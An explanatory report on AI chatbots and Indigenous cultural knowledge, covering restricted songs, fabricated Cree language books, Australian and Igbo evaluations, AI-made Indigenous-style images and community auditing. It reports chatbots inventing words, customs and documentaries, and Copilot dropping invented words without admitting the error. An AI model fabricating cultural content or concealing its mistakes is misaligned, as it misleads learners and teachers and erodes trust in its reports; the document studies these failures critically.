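When a chatbot refuses to share a restricted song, the person with the most to lose is a woman who asks for it as a member of the community it belongs to. If she is telling the truth, the chatbot is keeping her own inheritance from her because other people might lie. It should say plainly that it can't check her claim and that it isn't judging her. It can help her write to the community's cultural office, look for an association of members in her city, and find language lessons that the community has made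 public. If the office doesn't answer, she may be left with nothing, and the chatbot can't fix that. But a version of the song printed by an outsider a century ago might be wrong, and an initiated singer could tell her so.

The historian should get the fullest answer. The chatbot can discuss the ethnographer's methods, the book's publication and any objections from the community, and give a full reference to the book. The reference makes the words easier to find, but without it nobody could check the historian's work or hold the ethnographer to account. The historian can then decide, ideally after talking to the community, whether the argument needs a quotation.

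If the historian already has the book and pastes in a page, the chatbot can correct the spelling of the surrounding chapter without revealing anything new. Translating the song would let the historian understand words they couldn't before, so the chatbot should decline to translate it and offer to help with the rest of the chapter.

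## Preventing invented and imitated culture

A chatbot that withholds a restricted song can still invent one and falsely attribute it to a real people. The invented song reveals no secret, but the user may teach it to others. Keeping restricted material out of a model therefore solves only part of the problem, and it can make invention more likely.

### Why models invent words and customs

A language model produces a likely continuation of a text whether or not its training data contained the answer. If a user asks about French cooking, thousands of pages in that data may support the same answer. If the user asks about a ceremony that only two web pages describe, the model has learned little about that ceremony but a lot about how people write about ceremonies in general. It may then invent details that are common in such writing, such as an elder, a fire and a lesson about the land. The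 invented answer reads as smoothly as a true one because the model produces both in the same way.

David Gerhard, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, explained in APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* that generative tools with little information on a subject "can sometimes just make up an answer, rather than say they don't know". User feedback can reinforce this. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) points out that some groups are far better represented than others, both in the training data and among the users whose feedback adjusts a model. A user who can't read Cree can't recognize invented Cree, and may rate it higher than "I don't know".

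Suppose a people withdraws all its published creation stories from a training set. The model still learns the people's name from tourist brochures and adventure novels, and learns creation stories from other parts of the world. When a teacher asks for one of the people's stories, the model can invent one from this material, and nothing in its training would contradict it. Filters that wrongly delete Indigenous writing have the same effect, even though no community asked for the deletion.

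Withholding a secret song does little harm to a model's accuracy, because a general chatbot should not recite it anyway, but withholding a dictionary, a local newspaper and a published history does much more harm, because these could have corrected the model's mistakes.

### Objecting to both inclusion and distortion

A community may object when a company trains a model on its texts, and also when a model misrepresents it because those texts were missing from the training data. *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "paradox of participation". Communities risk losing control of their knowledge if they share it, but not taking part leaves Western biases in place.

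Both views have Indigenous and other supporters. At a UN event covered by Spotted Elk, Anne Torill Nordsletta of the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research said that Indigenous peoples should not be "invisible in the data used to build AI". Monash University advises teachers that refusal is "a valid, informed stance", but also quotes a warning that AI built without Indigenous perspectives could undo some of Indigenous people's work in universities.

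A community can consistently refuse to have its knowledge used in a model and object when the model invents or imitates its culture. Similarly, a woman can refuse to sit for a portrait and still complain if a newspaper prints a stranger's photograph above her name. A developer can respect both objections by building a model that has little information about the community and discloses this to users, although they then get less help.

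A community that shares its texts also can't be sure that AI models will describe it more accurately. It loses control of the texts immediately, but a few hundred pages may have little effect on a general model. It could instead release only a word list and a public history at first, then test whether the model improves before sharing more.

### The Plains Cree language books

Spotted Elk's 2025 article also mentioned some inaccurate Indigenous language books found by APTN, Canada's Indigenous television broadcaster, which looked into them after complaints on social media. One complaint came from Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario and had ordered an Ojibwe book from Amazon. She told Becking, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, that the book probably looked like a great resource at first glance but was "riddled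 with inaccurate translations".

The books had almost identical covers, cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars, and were about languages including Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot. APTN could find no trace of "Thomas Bear", the supposed expert behind the Plains Cree volumes. Kevin Lewis, a Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, skimmed a sample and found most words were mistranslated or made up. The book had a purported list of common adjectives, but Lewis said adjectives don't fully exist in Cree, whose sentences center on verbs.

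In the technical report *AI* (2024), Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, checked the first entries for verbs and nouns. Five of the eight verbs were entirely wrong, two were close in meaning, and one was roughly right. Three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong.

| Cree word in the books | Meaning the books gave | Actual meaning, according to Arppe |
|---|---|---|
| amisk | time | beaver |
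| êkwa | thing | and |
| itêw | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| mîcisow | get | he or she has a meal |
| miyo | do | good, well |

Arppe then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar results. It translated *kīhkīw* as "to sing" in one answer and "big" in another. It also gave "to speak" for *nōhkom*, which means "my grandmother". Nobody has proved who or what wrote the books, but this resemblance makes AI a likely source. APTN ran the introduction to one book through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100 per cent AI-generated, though such detectors are unreliable. The check covered only 15 entries, and the ChatGPT of October 2024 was much weaker than today's, so the error rates can't be applied to current models.

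Arppe at first feared that someone had scraped his laboratory's Cree dictionary, but he found no sign of direct copying. Copying it without permission would have wronged the people who made it, but learners would at least have got real Cree words.

Amazon removed the Plains Cree adjectives book and several others after APTN contacted it. A few similar books stayed on sale, and an Ojibwe series that had disappeared came back under new listings. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but the disclosure helps buyers only if it is honest and Amazon shows it to them. The wider problem has continued. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study that found thousands of self-published Amazon books whose text was at least half AI-generated.

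Such books harm beginners most, because beginners can't recognise the errors and may repeat them to their children. If crawlers collect the books, future models may also learn from them. Lewis thought the books showed how many people want to learn, and called for more language programmes, including online ones for people in cities.

### An Australian test of teaching materials

Australia's national curriculum requires teachers to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, but many feel unprepared. In *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot respond to such teachers, using increasingly complex prompts to imitate different levels of knowledge. They judged the answers against YARNS and the AIATSIS Guide, two frameworks, written or co-written by Indigenous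 authors, for choosing teaching resources. The frameworks help teachers check who made a resource, whom it credits, and whether it treats people and sensitive subjects properly.

ChatGPT and Copilot both consistently failed. When researchers asked for a Welcome to Country, which only traditional owners can give, ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and wrote an Acknowledgement of Country, which anyone can give, but called it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly but added invented words that it presented as an Indigenous language. When the researchers challenged it, Copilot removed the words without acknowledging the problem.

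For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that did not exist, with titles pieced together from real ones. It gave detailed advice on how to find them and corrected the error only after repeated questions. Another lesson plan included a task in which students would write as an Indigenous person during the war and "emphasise empathy". This task could encourage racist portrayals, and a teacher who needed the chatbot's help might lack the experience to see that risk.

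La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* reports as the study's main finding that generative AI separates Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians. The researchers' account for teachers describes failures but doesn't count prompts or errors, so it doesn't show how often failures occur. Some of the criteria would also be hard for any short text without references to meet. However, the invented documentaries would fail almost any standard, and the researchers note that a simple web search would often have served teachers better.

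### Fluency and cultural knowledge in Igbo

A model's good grammar can hide gaps in its cultural knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents CAB-Igbo, a test that measures grammar and cultural knowledge separately. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo, so the test also shows that poor coverage isn't limited to very small languages.

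The researchers wrote 296 questions from community sources, covering family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and social customs. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or dropped any they couldn't agree on. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version, which asked for a two-to-four-sentence explanation. Eight models answered in English and Igbo. An Igbo linguist then scored 1,415 open answers to a sample of 59 questions, marking cultural accuracy and language quality separately.

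On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 per cent for right options and 26.0 per cent for fully correct explanations. No other model scored above 4.5 per cent for explanations. Four mid-ranked models scored between 1.74 and 2 out of 2 for language, but only about 0.06 to 0.10 for cultural accuracy.

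Translation was not the main cause, since 93 per cent of the answers were mainly invention even when both question and answer were in English. Switching the questions from English to Igbo did not significantly change cultural accuracy for six of the eight models, though the language of the answers often got worse. Only Gemini's cultural accuracy improved in Igbo. A model trained specifically for African languages did no better than the other middle-ranking models.

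The gap between the models' multiple-choice and open-answer scores probably overstates how much they were guessing, because people also recognise more than they can explain. But some wrong options were easy to reject. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family first, one option recommended equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Only one linguist scored the open answers, and the models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026. For developers, the most important result is that neither fluent Igbo nor a high multiple-choice score shows that a model can explain Igbo customs.

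The researchers also had Gemini mark the other models' answers. Its marks closely matched the linguist's on language but hardly agreed on cultural accuracy, where they were far too high. A company therefore can't assume that one model will detect cultural details that another has invented.

### "Aboriginal-style" art and images of people

Generated art can cause harm even when it contains no factual errors, because it may imitate real designs well enough to compete with the artists who make them. An investigation by the Australian news site Crikey found dozens of AI images in Indigenous styles on Adobe Stock and Shutterstock, which sell pictures for commercial use. Sellers on Etsy and eBay also offered AI designs. One Shutterstock image came from a prompt for Wandjina, ancestral beings of the Kimberley region whom only certain peoples have the right to paint.

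In March 2025, *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) reported in the *National Indigenous Times* on pictures of supposed "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe's site. Many of the people shown did not look like Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Some had random body markings, and one man wore a headband that resembled a Native American design. Several descriptions used the offensive term "Aborigine". Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, said the generated art was "taking money away from real artists". Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and UN human rights fellow, suggested a boycott if Adobe did not act.

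Adobe replied that it continually audits its collections and was "on a journey of reconciliation". It said that content not marked as editorial "reflects the creative vision of its contributors and should not be interpreted as factual". That defence is weak for a photograph-like image labelled "Indigenous kids", which people buy for what it appears to show, though it is reasonable for a fantasy landscape. According to Crikey, Adobe's guidelines require content about race and ethnicity to be "correctly represented". Adobe did not explain how it trains its models. It sells AI images that contributors upload, so complaints about its site don't establish which generator made a picture or whose art that generator was trained on.

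Adobe protects individual artists more clearly than whole peoples. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Ansel Adams estate condemns Adobe for selling AI generated images*, Adobe's policy bans images made with prompts that name another artist or are otherwise meant to copy one. The company removed imitations of Adams's work after his estate complained publicly. A prompt for an "Aboriginal dot painting" names no artist, so it may not break the rule even if the result imitates a whole people's art.

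### Whether a style can belong to a group

In *The problem with AI generated images*, written for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains that traditional body markings are specific to each language group and follow strict rules. A generator is likely to mix designs from across the country, which makes distinct traditions look like one. Amy Allerton, a Gumbaynggirr and Bundjalung artist, told Crikey that it is "a big no-no" to give non-Indigenous people tools for making art based on her culture. Cheap imitations were common before AI. In 2022 a government inquiry found that non-Indigenous people made 75 per cent of Indigenous-style goods. Generators have since made imitation faster and cheaper.

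The main argument against group ownership is that artists have always learned by borrowing. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, so that one painter can't stop others from using dots. Aboriginal artists also borrow from one another. The modern dot-painting movement began at Papunya in central Australia in the early 1970s and spread widely, which would have been harder if its founders had owned the style. A platform that banned pictures for looking "Aboriginal" might remove the work of Aboriginal artists who don't paint as outsiders expect.

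Some Indigenous artists want to use generators themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* documents a project that began in 2023 and invited Indigenous artists and writers from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and elsewhere to explore the subject. The Conversation's *AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, which draws on work with Traditional Owners in the Kimberley, challenges the assumption that ancient cultures are static and cannot adapt to AI.

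The case for group control is strongest for clan designs and sacred figures, because custom already limits who may paint them and there is often someone to ask for permission. The case is much weaker for broad styles, such as the use of dots or earth colours. Platforms could refuse sacred figures and identifiable clan designs unless the custodians agree, and still allow these broad styles. They would need to pay custodians for advice, because image moderators can't be expected to recognise every design.

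False claims about who made a work are wrong regardless of who owns the style. In 2019 an Australian court fined Birubi Art 2.3 million dollars for misleading buyers into thinking Aboriginal people had made its Indonesian souvenirs. According to Crikey, Etsy bans false claims of Indigenous authorship, but only for North American peoples. Extending the ban to other Indigenous peoples would help buyers who want authentic work, but not artists who lose sales because some buyers just want a cheap pattern.

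### What developers can do, and how well it works

A model should name the specific people it is describing and the source it used. "An Igbo proverb, from this collection" is easier to check than "African wisdom". But a model asked for sources may invent them, as ChatGPT's imaginary documentaries show, so it should cite only documents its software has retrieved. Telling a model to answer as a local person doesn't reliably give it knowledge it lacks. In CAB-Igbo, such instructions raised some models' multiple-choice scores and lowered others'. Changing the imagined person's home between Imo and Ebonyi, two Igbo states, made almost no difference, but the correct answers were the same for both.

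Models should also answer "I don't know" when they are too likely to be wrong, and developers can set that threshold by comparing the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If a wrong Cree word harms a learner nine times as much as a right one helps, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. In a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, *k* is zero, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

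A model may estimate its own accuracy poorly in languages where it has little data. Developers need to check these estimates with fluent speakers and count how often the model declines to answer questions it could have answered. CAB-Igbo measured accuracy but did not test whether allowing a model to decline would have reduced invented answers.

For sacred content, a simple rule is better than a probability. A model should never compose a prayer, ceremony or sacred story and present it as a real people's own. It can follow this rule without information about what is secret, which it would need in order to withhold real restricted knowledge. The rule also leaves novelists free to invent a religion for an imaginary people. But a model may still break a rule it can state. Alterator and colleagues note that ChatGPT might warn that only an elder can deliver a Welcome to Country, yet in their test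 it offered its own text under that name.

Labelling something as AI-generated doesn't stop anyone from using it. Adobe Stock and Shutterstock had labelled the images that Crikey found, but one still appeared on a University of Western Australia web page about a referendum on Indigenous representation. A government-funded mining skills body used a generated picture of a woman to promote efforts to raise the profile of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women. Labels would work better if they stayed visible after the sale, and if buyers agreed not to present a generated person as a real member of a community.

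The most promising practice is to have the model answer from a collection that the community chooses and can correct. The University of New England in Australia builds AI assistants with Indigenous knowledge holders, using Indigenous-authored texts and prompts based on Indigenous teaching principles, according to its *Weaving Indigenous Wisdom into the curriculum with AI* (2026). There is still little published evidence of how much less such assistants invent than ordinary chatbots. A model can misread a good source or add to it, so the assistant should show users the original passage. A curated collection lets a community improve accuracy without giving its texts to a company for general training, but someone has to be paid to maintain it.

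### How a community can audit a model

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked teachers in Hawaiʻi what tools they would need to audit AI themselves, which means systematically testing its answers for harmful patterns. The state requires public schools to teach Hawaiian culture and language and also encourages them to use AI.

In March 2025 the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a Hawaiian immersion programme. They showed the educators output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a simulated Captain Cook who presented his voyages as feats of navigation, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and a carved bamboo stamp. Participants in the first two workshops then sketched ideas for auditing tools, and those in the other two developed some of these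 ideas into storyboards.

Half the teachers had already come across bias in AI tools. One had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Māui. The teachers worried about false information, shallow references to Hawaiian culture, Western versions of history, pictures that left out the islands' diversity, and content that portrayed a living culture as something from the past.

Workshop participants did not all see the same problems. Many found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of plantations' role in colonising Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the bamboo stamp, so they could not tell that the picture was wrong, while a Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture at once. A vote among all users could therefore overrule the people who know most.

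The teachers proposed tools to flag bad answers, show whose perspectives an answer includes or omits, and trace sources. They wanted to know who had taught a source's author, and who had taught that teacher, because people interpret the same proverb differently. An ordinary citation doesn't include this information. One teacher asked, "Who was their *kumu*?", using the Hawaiian word for teacher.

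Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension that would let teachers look up a source's lineage, report a bad answer, and send doubtful cases to more experienced members of the community. The reports would stay on local servers. Nobody has yet shown that the design catches more errors. The teachers who took part were volunteers from elementary schools on a single island, and the researchers who ran the workshops and analysed the results came from outside the culture.

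A community that wants to audit a model now could start with a much simpler process:

1. **Choose what to test.** Write open questions about public knowledge that people actually ask for, such as greetings, local history and visitor etiquette. Leave out restricted knowledge.
2. **Add questions with no true answer.** Ask about an invented festival or proverb. A good model says that it can't find it.
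3. **Choose qualified markers.** At least two people with the relevant knowledge should score each answer, record their reasons, and discuss disagreements without forcing a single verdict.
4. **Score separately.** Give different marks for language, accuracy, sources and willingness to admit ignorance.
5. **Repeat the test.** Ask each question more than once, keep the model's version and the date, and test again after an update.

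The number of questions limits what an audit can show. If a model invents something in 20 of 100 independent answers, the true rate is probably between about 12 and 28 per cent. If it invents nothing in 100 answers, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and at that rate a popular chatbot would give thousands of false answers.

Participants in the Hawaiʻi workshops disagreed about who should govern an audit. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred each school to decide. Zhao and colleagues warn against putting too much of the work on marginalised people, and note that researchers may have little incentive to maintain a tool after a project ends. They gave each participant a $40 gift card, which is reasonable payment for a workshop but couldn't fund years of expert checking.

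The company that sells the model should pay most of the cost, because it earns the revenue and would otherwise have its errors checked for free. A school system that promotes AI should also pay for teachers' time. To protect the auditors' independence, the company could pay into a fund controlled by the community or a trusted third party, and have no power to choose the markers or block publication.

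The community should own the questions, model answers and reports. If the company trained on them, it would get new cultural data through the audit, and the model might pass the next test by memorising the answers. The community can share enough examples for the company to fix a fault, and keep the rest for retesting. The community may also decide that the model is not good enough to use. The teachers in Hawaiʻi mostly wanted to know whether a particular lesson was fit for their class, or whether to use AI at all, and rarely talked about improving companies' products.
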